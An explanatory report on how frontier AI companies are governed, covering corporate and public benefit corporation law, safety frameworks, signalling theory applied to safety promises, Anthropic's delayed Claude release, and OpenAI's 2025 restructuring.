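# Costly Signals of Safety Commitment by AI Developers, and Whether Safety-Minded Directors Can Restrain Commercial Pressure

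## How AI companies are governed and why their safety promises are hard to judge

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, routinely say that they put safety ahead of profit. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have also each let a body outside their investors' control choose most or all of the company's directors, and many developers publish rules about when a model is too dangerous to release. People who follow the industry disagree on how much these measures reveal about the companies' intentions and whether they change what the companies build and sell.

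Part of the disagreement is over whether AI companies' safety promises are costly signals or cheap talk. A costly signal is a statement or act that has already required a sacrifice from the sender, or that will harm the sender if it does not follow through. Cheap talk is a statement the sender can make and abandon without losing anything. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of company law, because most of an AI company's safety promises depend at some point on its board of directors.

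### Boards and directors

Shareholders own a corporation but do not run it. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, part of the law that governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's companies and most other large American ones, a board of directors manages the business or directs those who do. The board hires and fires the chief executive and oversees long-term plans, while executives handle nearly everything else. Directors normally decide by majority vote. They can delegate almost all of their power to a committee, even one with a single member, but a committee cannot change the company's bylaws (its internal rules) or approve matters that legally require a shareholder vote. A "safety committee" may therefore be a discussion group or hold nearly the full authority of the board, depending on the resolution or bylaw behind it.

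Shareholders normally elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove one without giving a reason. The charter, a company's founding document, can instead let one class of shares elect certain directors, whom only that class can then remove without cause. Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, depend on such arrangements. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the usual bargain, in which investors take preferred shares and board seats and use the board to influence who runs the company, what it spends and whether to sell it. A special class of shares can give the same power over a board to people with no money in the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of financially disinterested trustees, uses such a class to elect a majority of Anthropic's board.

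Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law, explains loyalty as acting in good faith for the corporation rather than for oneself, which also rules out breaking the law to make a profit. Care means gathering the important information before deciding. Courts generally step in over a lack of care only when it amounts to gross negligence, and even then a charter can spare directors from paying damages. Under the business judgment rule, courts also will not second-guess an informed, good-faith decision by a board without conflicts of interest, even if the decision turns out badly.

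The law lets directors choose whether to delay or release a model, so safety depends heavily on what they believe and know. If shareholders sued a board for holding back a lucrative model over fears of lawsuits and a ruined reputation, the board would very probably win, since it could defend the delay as good for the company in the long run. A board that read its staff's reports and then approved a hasty release would probably win too. Directors learn most of what they know about a model from the people whose work they oversee, and the Code protects directors who rely on such reports in good faith.

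Independent directors are supposed to help here, but they can still have a large financial stake in the company. An independent director is a board member with no job at the company and no other tie thought to bias judgement. Under the NYSE (2026) rules for companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, most directors must be independent, and the board itself decides who qualifies. Some ties disqualify a director, such as a job at the company within the past three years, or more than $120,000 a year from it on top of director's fees. A large shareholding does not, because the exchange is concerned with independence from management, so a venture capitalist whose fund stands to gain billions from a fast release can count as independent. If one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors, the company does not have to have a majority of independent directors.

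A director's independence does not depend on their views about AI. A safety director, meaning one chosen or known for concern about severe risks from AI, may not be independent, and an independent director may have no view on those risks.

### Public benefit corporations and nonprofit control

The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider employees, customers or the public only to the extent that this advances the stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit form that Delaware introduced in 2013, and so is OpenAI's business. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter.

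People could mostly only guess how much difference this makes until July 2026, when the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in *Drakes Landing*. Shareholders had sued over the rescue of MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower was running out of cash, and its directors accepted a loan from two existing lenders and gave them an option to convert debt into shares at $2.25 each. The company's last financing round, in 2021, had valued a share at $15.50. The option could raise the lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%. If MPower had been an ordinary company, the court would have asked whether the directors had followed a process reasonably designed to get the best price. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this standard does not fit directors who must weigh price against other things, and dismissed the suit.

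So PBC directors can accept less money for the sake of the mission with less fear of losing in court, at least when control of the company changes hands. The ruling doesn't require them to. The Delaware Code's test for a balancing decision is easy to meet. Directors must be informed, have no personal stake in the outcome, and not choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. That test seems to protect a board that gave profit nearly all the weight just as well as one that favored the mission.

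Enforcement is also weak. A PBC's public benefit creates no duty from its directors to the public, so the people it is meant to help cannot sue to enforce it. Stockholders can sue, but only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth $500 billion, they would need $10 billion of stock. A PBC must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that have gone public or are going public, and describes case law on their directors' duties as scarce. It is unclear what a court would do about a board that plainly neglected its mission.

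A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors must use its assets for its stated purpose and may not pay out a surplus to insiders. If they break these rules, typically a state attorney general, rather than an investor, can sue them. A nonprofit also cannot sell shares, which is a serious handicap in an industry that spends enormous sums on computing. Nonprofit control avoids this problem by letting a for-profit company raise money from investors while the nonprofit keeps the right to appoint and remove that company's directors. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's PBC in this way.

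The Foundation and Anthropic's trust can both be called mission guardians, meaning people or bodies outside investors' control with the power to put a company's mission above profit. PBC status alone does not create a mission guardian, because it changes what directors may consider but not who chooses them.

### Safety frameworks and the path to a release

Boards rarely work out from scratch whether a particular model is safe. Developers have written safety frameworks for that purpose, which are published policies on which risks they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic adopted the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original version set out capability levels and the protections each required, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not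 put those protections in place in time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, lists twelve companies with such frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and first proposed these frameworks, found that all twelve describe safeguards on release and some kind of accountability. Nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how the thresholds work. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it can meaningfully help a novice, someone with only basic technical training, to create a known threat. It rates a model "Critical" if the model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering process for certain agents without human help. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs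 them during development. OpenAI promises to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards.

The decision to release a model then moves up through the company's ranks. Staff test the model and write reports on its capabilities and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews both reports and judges how much risk remains. According to OpenAI, the group then recommends to the leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the chief executive or a designated alternative makes the final decision. Above the leadership, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process and can halt a release.

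A decision to release a model usually goes through testing, then an internal safety group, then the chief executive and finally the board, though companies differ in how much of this process they spell out. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's prospectus for investors did not seem to contain an explicit rule sending such decisions to the board. Even where the board has a clear role, it comes last, and outsiders will probably hear nothing from it about an ordinary release, so they cannot tell whether it reviewed the release carefully or not at all.

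Checking whether a company has kept to its own safety framework is hard because the crucial findings are matters of judgement, even when the framework sets thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, describes deciding whether a model has reached a threshold as a holistic judgement on all the evidence. OpenAI's documents also differ in how they define the harms they cover. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, while "severe harm" in the separate *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

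Companies also rewrite these documents often. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic calls a voluntary framework, lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its *Preparedness Framework* after its Astra model came near a Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so OpenAI's release path may change as well. Revision can be reasonable, because the science is young and a rule written for the models of 2023 may make little sense for those of 2026. But a company can drop a promise in the next version of its framework unless something outside the framework prevents it.

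California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the developers still write the contents. OpenAI has named its *Frontier Governance Framework*, rather than the older and better-known *Preparedness Framework*, as the document that meets this requirement.

### What outsiders cannot see

Readers learn almost nothing about an AI developer's commitment to safety from its announcement that safety comes first. Suppose the leaders of one developer would give up a year's revenue rather than release a model they believed dangerous, while the leaders of another care about safety only as far as it is profitable. Both want to hire researchers who worry about AI, reassure business customers and stay on good terms with regulators, so both make the announcement in much the same words. The same is true of many steps that are easy to take, such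 as publishing a framework full of escape clauses or putting a respected academic on an advisory panel.

A company's behaviour is weak evidence of its commitment to safety, because a committed developer and one that only claims to be committed act alike until caution conflicts with profit. The decisions that would distinguish them mostly happen in private. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies need not make much public. Outside access has improved somewhat. In November 2026, OpenAI began to let METR and three other organisations evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Assessors like these may well discover that a safeguard does not work, but they are much less able to discover whether the chief executive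 would keep a working one if a rival were about to take the market.

Intent is also hard to attribute to a company, because founders, later executives, investors and staff want different things, and people leave. When a developer drops a pledge, its leaders may have given in to commercial pressure or honestly concluded that the pledge was a mistake, and the press release will read the same either way.

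Whether a promise or governance structure is evidence of its makers' sincerity is therefore a separate question from whether directors can enforce it once it costs money. Sincere founders may set up a board too weak to restrain their successors. A company may also give trustees real power for cynical reasons, perhaps to attract recruits, and later find that it cannot take that power back. Even legal authority does not guarantee that directors will prevail. OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023, but he was back in the job within days.

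Evidence on both questions comes from several kinds of sources, each with different gaps. Signalling theory, a branch of economics, gives the conditions under which a promise separates sincere senders from insincere ones, but someone still has to show that those conditions hold. Charters, trust agreements and settlements with attorneys general establish who may overrule whom, but not whether anyone will. Financial filings show how large the commercial pressure is. The record of kept and dropped pledges is the most direct test of follow-through. Delayed or restricted releases come closest to showing what a company will give up for safety, provided that the delay was a real sacrifice and had no commercial motive. The OpenAI crisis of 2023 is a rare case of directors using their strongest power in public. Testimony and incidents since 2024 give some indication of what safety directors do in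 ordinary times, but the accounts come mostly from people with a stake in the story. Boards in other industries provide far more cases than AI does, but they are less comparable.

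## Signalling theory: when a promise is evidence of intent

Economists usually test a promise by asking whether someone who did not mean it would have made it anyway. Michael Spence developed this idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), an article about why employers reward education. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant is, and every applicant wants to look productive. In Spence's example, some workers produce 2 units and others 1, and schooling teaches them nothing useful. A year of school costs the less productive workers 1 unit in money and effort, but only half a unit for the more productive workers, who find it easier.

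Suppose school teaches workers nothing, but employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of it and 1 to everyone else. That schooling costs productive workers 0.75 and the others 1.5, so only the productive workers enrol to earn the extra 1. Employers can then tell the two groups apart by their diplomas.

The diploma works as a signal because it is harder for one group to earn than the other. If school were equally hard for everyone, both groups would enrol or neither would. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and entrepreneurship, applies this logic to generative AI, which makes many signals much easier to produce. Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse* describes related research on written job applications, which estimated that wages would fall 5% once language models removed the applications' value as a signal, and that less able workers would gain at the expense of abler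 ones. Similarly, any developer with competent policy staff can write a polished safety framework, so readers can learn little about the company from the document's length and fluency.

At the far end is cheap talk, which requires no sacrifice from the sender. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that it can still inform when the sender and receiver want roughly the same thing, but that it becomes vaguer as their interests diverge. A developer that warns customers its model is bad at tax law is fairly believable, since neither side gains from the mistakes. "We put safety first" is harder to believe, because every developer gains if people accept it.

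MIT IDE's *Can costly signals fix hiring* gives an example of cheap talk becoming less informative. Online job platforms let freelancers state, for free, how many hours a week they had for new work. At first, workers who claimed high availability received more invitations and were more likely to sign contracts. Eventually 88.6% of workers claimed 30 hours or more, however busy they were, and they accepted invitations barely more often than those who claimed less.

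### Sunk costs, tied hands and two further mechanisms

Political scientists took up the theory to explain how a government convinces a rival that it will fight. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) traces the standard account to James Fearon, who in 1997 distinguished two ways of doing this. A government can sink costs, which means spending something now that it cannot recover whatever it does next. Or it can tie its hands by creating a cost that it will bear only if it backs down, such as the humiliation its leader would suffer by retreating from a public threat.

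A sunk cost doesn't change the sender's later choices, so it can only reveal what the sender already wanted. Tied hands do change those choices, and a government that never wanted to fight may do so to avoid the humiliation of backing down. Real signals often mix the two. Mobilising an army, for example, costs money immediately and also makes victory more likely if war comes.

Quek noticed that Fearon's mechanisms differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. The two remaining combinations are installment costs and reducible costs. Installment costs fall in the future whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a military base in an ally's territory. Reducible costs come first, but the sender recovers some of them by following through. A government that builds bomb shelters has spent the money either way, but the shelters reduce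 its losses only if there is a war. Quek also gives the example of someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed.

Quek then tested the mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory, learned that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated how likely the country was to carry it out. With sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a threat with a cost of 2 was no more credible than one with no cost, while a threat with a cost of 10 was much more credible. Only reducible costs made threats more credible at both levels.

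These results concern what onlookers believe about an imaginary country, which may have little to do with who is sincere. An earlier experiment by Quek suggests that observers can fail to act on a signal that does carry information about intent. Players randomly assigned a strong motive to fight were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents were just as likely to give way whether or not they saw this signal.

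### The CSET paper and the delayed release of Claude

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They define costly signals as "statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price" if it backs down or fails to make good on them, whether the loss is political, reputational or monetary. The paper includes both tied hands and sunk costs, although the definition, read literally, excludes sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it keeps its word.

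| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only if the sender backs down | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems, or tools that account for the use of AI chips |
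| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender can offset them | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Some of the paper's examples, such as the licensing and registration requirements it lists under sunk costs, suit governments better than companies. A state may show that it is serious by imposing these requirements, but a company that complies with them shows only that it obeys the law. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

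The paper's third case study compares two companies' attempts to show that they were responsible. In March 2023, OpenAI published GPT-4 with a "system card", a document describing the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Researchers liked it, but according to the paper it was less effective as a signal of commitment because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a low-key "research preview", but its success alarmed competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through internal review faster. A signal also depends on its audience reading it as the sender intended, a condition that *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls uptake.

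Imbrie, Daniels and Toner judged Anthropic more favorably than OpenAI. They wrote that Anthropic had shown its willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting" by holding Claude back until another company had released a similarly capable product. They classed the lost revenue as an installment cost. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and the comparison set off a quarrel there.

Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it, according to the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It began to deploy Claude once the gap with the best public models had narrowed. Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, reports that the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars, and that many people in AI safety took it as a sign that Anthropic put safety above money and acclaim. NDTV reported that Anthropic's chief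 executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in February 2026 that delaying the release was "very commercially expensive" and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

This probably reveals something about Anthropic's intentions, though less than "billions" suggests. A sacrifice is evidence of motive only to the extent that the person making it expected the loss. In the summer of 2022 no chatbot had yet become a mass-market product, and OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be a sensation. Perrigo writes that Amodei knew a release could bring "fame and fortune", so he did expect to give something up. But the right measure is what Anthropic, then a startup of about 50 people, thought it was giving up, perhaps with a large discount for the chance that the product would flop.

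The classification is also shaky. Quek distinguishes between installments the sender must keep paying and those it can stop paying, and notes that the second kind may need something else to hold the sender to them. Anthropic could have ended its losses at any time by releasing Claude, and it had made no public pledge not to. The CSET researchers also could not see the company's motives. They wrote that Anthropic was not trying to recoup its losses through a larger market share, which assumes much of what the signal is supposed to prove.

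The delay is better evidence of intent than most publicised gestures because few outsiders knew about Claude in 2022, so Anthropic could expect little immediate credit for withholding it. The credit came later, after Anthropic described the decision publicly. Retelling the story costs Anthropic nothing and helps its business, but the delay was still costly at the time.

Anthropic may have been sincere in delaying Claude's release and still achieved very little. Amodei says that the delay was meant to avoid an arms race and that "probably the world gained a few months". Inside Retail reports that in mid-November 2022 rumours of Anthropic's project prompted Sam Altman to order a chatbot as quickly as possible, and that staff had about two weeks to ship what became ChatGPT. OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023. If this account is right, building Claude helped to start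 the race that withholding it was supposed to prevent.

### A small model of screening and binding

A promise can be useful in two ways. In screening, only a committed company would find the promise worth making, so making it reveals intent. In binding, breaking the promise would harm the company so much that it keeps the promise whatever its intent. The simple model below helps to separate the two, using illustrative numbers that are not estimates for any real developer.

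A company that makes a safety promise gains a benefit *b*, such as easier recruitment or friendlier regulators, if people believe the promise. With probability *q*, the promise later conflicts with profit. Breaking it then brings a gain *g* and a penalty *k*.

A purely commercial company compares this with making no promise, in which case it would take *g* when the chance came. If it has promised, it can keep its word and lose *g*, or break its word, take *g* and lose *k*. It picks the smaller loss, so by promising it loses min(*g*, *k*) in a clash and *q* · min(*g*, *k*) on average. It therefore promises if *b* > *q* · min(*g*, *k*), and keeps the promise if *k* ≥ *g*.

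A committed company values keeping the promise at more than *g*, so it would have turned down the money anyway. The promise therefore costs it nothing extra, and it promises whenever *b* is positive. Yoder (2026), writing about signals between states in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, makes the general point that a credible signal has to be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender, but not necessarily to the honest one.

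Let *q* be 0.5 and *g* be 100, and suppose that 30 companies in every 100 are committed.

| *b* | *k* | Average cost of promising to a commercial company | What the commercial company does | Chance that a company is committed, once it has promised | Chance that it keeps the promise in a clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2.5 | Promises, then breaks | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 50 | 25 | Does not promise | 100% | 100% |
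| 60 | 120 | 50 | Promises and keeps | 30% | 100% |

The last two columns follow from Bayes' rule, which here only requires counting companies. With a penalty of 5, all 100 companies promise and 30 of them are committed, so hearing the promise should not change an outsider's estimate of whether a company is committed. A careful audience would discount such a promise, which would reduce *b*, but commercial companies would keep promising as long as *b* stayed above 2.5.

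With a penalty of 50, the 30 committed companies promise and the 70 commercial ones stay silent. The outsider's estimate of the probability that a company is committed therefore rises from 30% to 100% if it promises and falls to zero if it doesn't. The penalty is still too small to make a commercial company keep a promise, but it is large enough that a company expecting to break its promise does better by not making one.

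If the benefit is 60 and the penalty is 120, everyone promises again and the estimate goes back to 30%. But now everyone also keeps the promise, because the penalty for breaking it is larger than the gain of 100.

Later conduct adds information only in some of these cases. When the penalty is 5, a company that keeps its promise through a real clash has shown that it is committed, and one that breaks it has shown the opposite. When the penalty is 120, even an uncommitted company has reason to keep its promise, so doing so is not evidence of commitment. People who praise a developer for keeping its word therefore need some idea of the penalty it would have faced for breaking it.

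An outsider who cares only about the conduct a promise covers should be just as happy with a promise that binds the developer as with one that reveals its intent. Intent matters more for conduct the promise does not cover. In AI that is a lot, since nobody can list in advance every dangerous thing a future model might do.

Real companies won't divide this neatly. Suppose that in the screening case a fifth of the commercial companies promise anyway, perhaps because they expect to escape the penalty, and that half of the committed ones don't promise, for reasons discussed below. Then 14 commercial and 15 committed companies promise. A promise is still useful evidence, though far from proof, because it raises the estimated chance that a company is committed from 30% to about 52%, while not promising lowers it to about 21%.

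### Why the conditions are hard to meet

The gain from breaking a promise can outgrow the penalty. If *g* rises to 500 after a company has made the binding promise in the last row, the company will break it, pay the penalty of 120 and come out 380 ahead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call a related difficulty the power shift problem. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and conclude that the penalty for reneging must exceed what even an aggressive government would expect to gain, which might be enormous. One of their suggestions is escrow, in which a state hands over assets and gets them back only if it keeps its promise, but they note that even substantial sums may be too small.

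The stakes for AI companies are smaller than that, but they have grown quickly. Anthropic was a startup of about 50 people when it held Claude back. By August 2026 it was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*). A penalty fixed in dollars stays the same as a company's sales grow, but damage to its reputation may increase because it has more customers to lose.

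Yoder adds that power shifts undermine reassurance in particular. A weak state may cooperate because others constrain it, so its good behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do once it is strong. Fearon's and Quek's main examples are threats, which tend to become more credible as a state's power grows, because the state becomes more willing to fight. A safety promise is a reassurance, so it is harder to make credible as the promiser's power grows. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's delay in 2022 is weaker evidence of how it would treat a dangerous and very lucrative model today.

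A company's personnel may also turn over, and the aims of those who stay can drift. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. The model and the standard theories leave it out, because they treat a company as permanently committed or permanently commercial. With type shift, even a perfect screening result becomes less reliable over time. If a committed company had a 10% chance each year of becoming a commercial one, the probability that it was still committed would fall from 100% to about 73% after three years.

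A costly act may also be worth its cost as advertising. In the screening case, the benefit of a promise was 10 and its average cost to a commercial company was 25. If customers and recruits come to value safety and the benefit rises to 30, commercial companies will promise as well, then break their promises when safety and profit clash. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, told Perrigo that the company's "essential bet" was to show "that a safer technology makes more money". If Clark is right, that helps safety but makes intentions harder to read, because a company that cared only about money would do the same things.

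Signals based on sunk costs are especially vulnerable to bluffing. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from lulling its rivals, and so will spend at least as much to look restrained. A company that planned to exploit its reputation later might also outspend a sincere one on safety research. This seems less likely for companies than for states, because a trusted name can be worth a lot to honest owners too, but a large safety budget alone can't rule it out.

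Generous acts can have motives other than safety that stay hidden, sometimes for years. Willison (2026) reproduces an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board in October 2022, which became public through the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He argued that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. Outsiders who hadn't seen the email could easily have taken such a release as a sacrifice for the sake of openness.

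Companies can also negotiate a smaller penalty or write terms that let them avoid it. If the company in the screening case can replace its promise with a weaker one and suffer only a few days of bad press, *k* may be 15 rather than 50. The average penalty from making the promise then falls to 7.5, below the benefit of 10, so commercial companies make it too. The relevant penalty is therefore the one for the least damaging way out, which is often revising the policy rather than openly breaking it. A promise to investors or trustees has the same weakness if they can waive it and have reasons to do so.

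Finally, an honest company may be unable to afford the signal. In the model, a promise costs a committed company nothing extra, but real signals such as a long delay cost every company money. Yoder finds this problem typical of reassurance between states. The most prominent signals tend to leave even well-meaning states more vulnerable, so some do not send them, which makes dishonest states harder to tell apart from them. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has complained that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work makes this pressure harder to bear.

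Anthropic's *Core views* makes a more principled version of this excuse. It argues that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, and that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious groups working on systems far behind the frontier. A company that believes this has a sincere reason to refuse some sacrifices. But an insincere company would give the same reason, and the theory offers no way to tell the two companies apart unless the company states in advance which sacrifices it would make.

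### Whether low-cost promises still help

A company's actions are hard to interpret on their own. Altman's email shows how misleading a generous release could have been. And when a company ships a model after two weeks of testing, it is often unclear without an earlier statement whether it cut its testing short or followed its usual practice. *What's Going on With OpenAI's Messaging?* recommends ignoring what OpenAI says and looking only at what it does. This is sound advice about vague assurances, but it goes too far if applied to every statement.

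A better argument for promises that are easy to make is that they give other people a standard to enforce. When Anthropic amended its central safety pledge in 2026, critics could compare the new text with the old one. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, accused Anthropic of dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. Employees can use such a text too. Amodei says Anthropic's first safety framework gave people inside other companies "permission" to argue for something similar, according to The Decoder.

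OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks after Anthropic did, which fits Amodei's account. It fits the sceptical account just as well, because commercial companies copy cheap signals that earn goodwill. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, told Perrigo that these voluntary processes "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive" and that governments needed to back them with regulation.

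A promise that nearly every company makes does not show which companies are committed to safety. Seven leading companies accepted the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023 (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. But only the twelve companies on METR's list had published one, so at least eight of the twenty had not kept their promise. Because publishing a framework is easy, failing to publish one is stronger evidence of carelessness than publishing one is of commitment.

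In the model, a promise that is easy to make raises the penalty for breaking it from zero to a small amount, such as 5. That won't stop a company from breaking its word for a gain of 100, but it may well do so for a gain of 3. Most conflicts between safety and profit probably involve gains closer to 3, such as skipping another week of testing or leaving an embarrassing paragraph out of a report. Such a promise can therefore improve ordinary conduct and still fail in the rare case that people worry about most.

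Even this modest benefit depends on how the promise is worded and on someone checking that it was kept. No critic or court could show that a company had broken a promise to "take safety seriously", but they could show that it had broken a promise to run a named test before release, provided that outsiders can find out whether the test was run. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, says the real value of such commitments lies in how they fit into a wider system of industry and government oversight. Regulators can write a voluntary practice into law, as California did when it required large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and *k* then includes legal penalties as well as bad press.

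Precise promises expose a company to criticism that it could avoid by promising nothing. If critics punish only broken promises, developers will learn to make fewer promises or vaguer ones, and those committed to safety will lose a way of showing it.

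## OpenAI's legal documents: nonprofit control and the safety committee's powers

A promise in a corporate charter or contract is harder to drop than one in a company policy, because somebody outside management usually has to agree to the change. OpenAI has made such promises twice. It chose the first set itself in 2019, and two state attorneys general insisted on the second in October 2025 as a condition of letting it restructure.

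### The capped-profit company and the Charter

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The founders hoped to fund this work with donations. Donations could not cover the cost of computing, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from the company's lawyers to California's attorney general. GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier.

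In 2019 the board set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors and employees could earn from it. Any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. A hypothetical investor that put in $1 billion under a tenfold cap would collect at most $10 billion, so it would have no financial reason to want OpenAI to take risks in pursuit of a larger return.

OpenAI told investors that its duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. According to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, the subsidiary's operating agreement contained the same rule, so it legally bound the people running the company. The nonprofit also reserved the rights to AGI. Microsoft, a major investor, had rights only to OpenAI's other technology, so the nonprofit could have kept AGI off the market.

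This structure cost OpenAI some investment. According to the letter, many potential investors stayed out of recent funding rounds because of it, and those who did invest made near-term changes a condition. OpenAI had reason to stress this burden because it was defending its plan to restructure, and Obsolete points to an earlier Bloomberg report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed. The structure also had commercial uses, since former employees quoted in the letter called it critical to attracting and retaining talent. OpenAI's choice of this structure in 2019 is therefore some evidence that its leaders meant what they said, but they may not have foreseen how much money it would put at risk.

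The Charter, OpenAI's statement of principles, contains a more dramatic promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The aim was to avoid a late-stage race that left no time for safety precautions. OpenAI could lose most of its business by keeping this promise and might lose almost nothing by breaking it, because OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is close enough to AGI and careful enough to deserve help. In the terms of the earlier model, *g* is enormous and *k* is small, so a purely commercial company could have made the promise just as readily.

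In 2025, the attorneys general tried to give the Charter more weight by requiring the new company to publish it and use its principles in carrying out the mission. But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) says the promise to assist a rival does not legally bind the company because it is not in the certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain is a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and two advocacy groups. An attorney general could easily show that OpenAI had taken the Charter off its website, but would find it much harder to show that a rival had qualified for help and OpenAI had refused it.

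### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a PBC that would run the business on its own, while the nonprofit spent its money on health care, education and science. It gave up part of this plan in May 2025, after what the Delaware Department of Justice called "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). OpenAI completed the restructuring that October with the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still in control of the PBC. The table draws on a comparison by Not For Private Gain.

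| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | No more than a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors and can block decisions on safety and security |
| Mission against profit | Mission comes first | Directors balance the two at best | Only the mission counts on safety and security; directors balance the two elsewhere |
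| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the value rises tenfold |

OpenAI's leaders had proposed ending nonprofit control and kept it in response to pressure, so the 2025 terms reveal little about their intentions. In their May 2025 letter, they still said directors would balance the mission against shareholders' interests, as in any public benefit corporation. The attorneys general later imposed the condition that only the mission counts in safety decisions. Terms adopted this way can bind a company, but they do not help outsiders distinguish developers committed to safety from those that are not.

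SoftBank had invested $30 billion with a right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring did not go ahead. Obsolete reports that its finance chief said of the May plan that "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's perspective. This major investor evidently did not expect the nonprofit to obstruct it, although the finance chief spoke before the attorneys general had obtained the mission-only rule.

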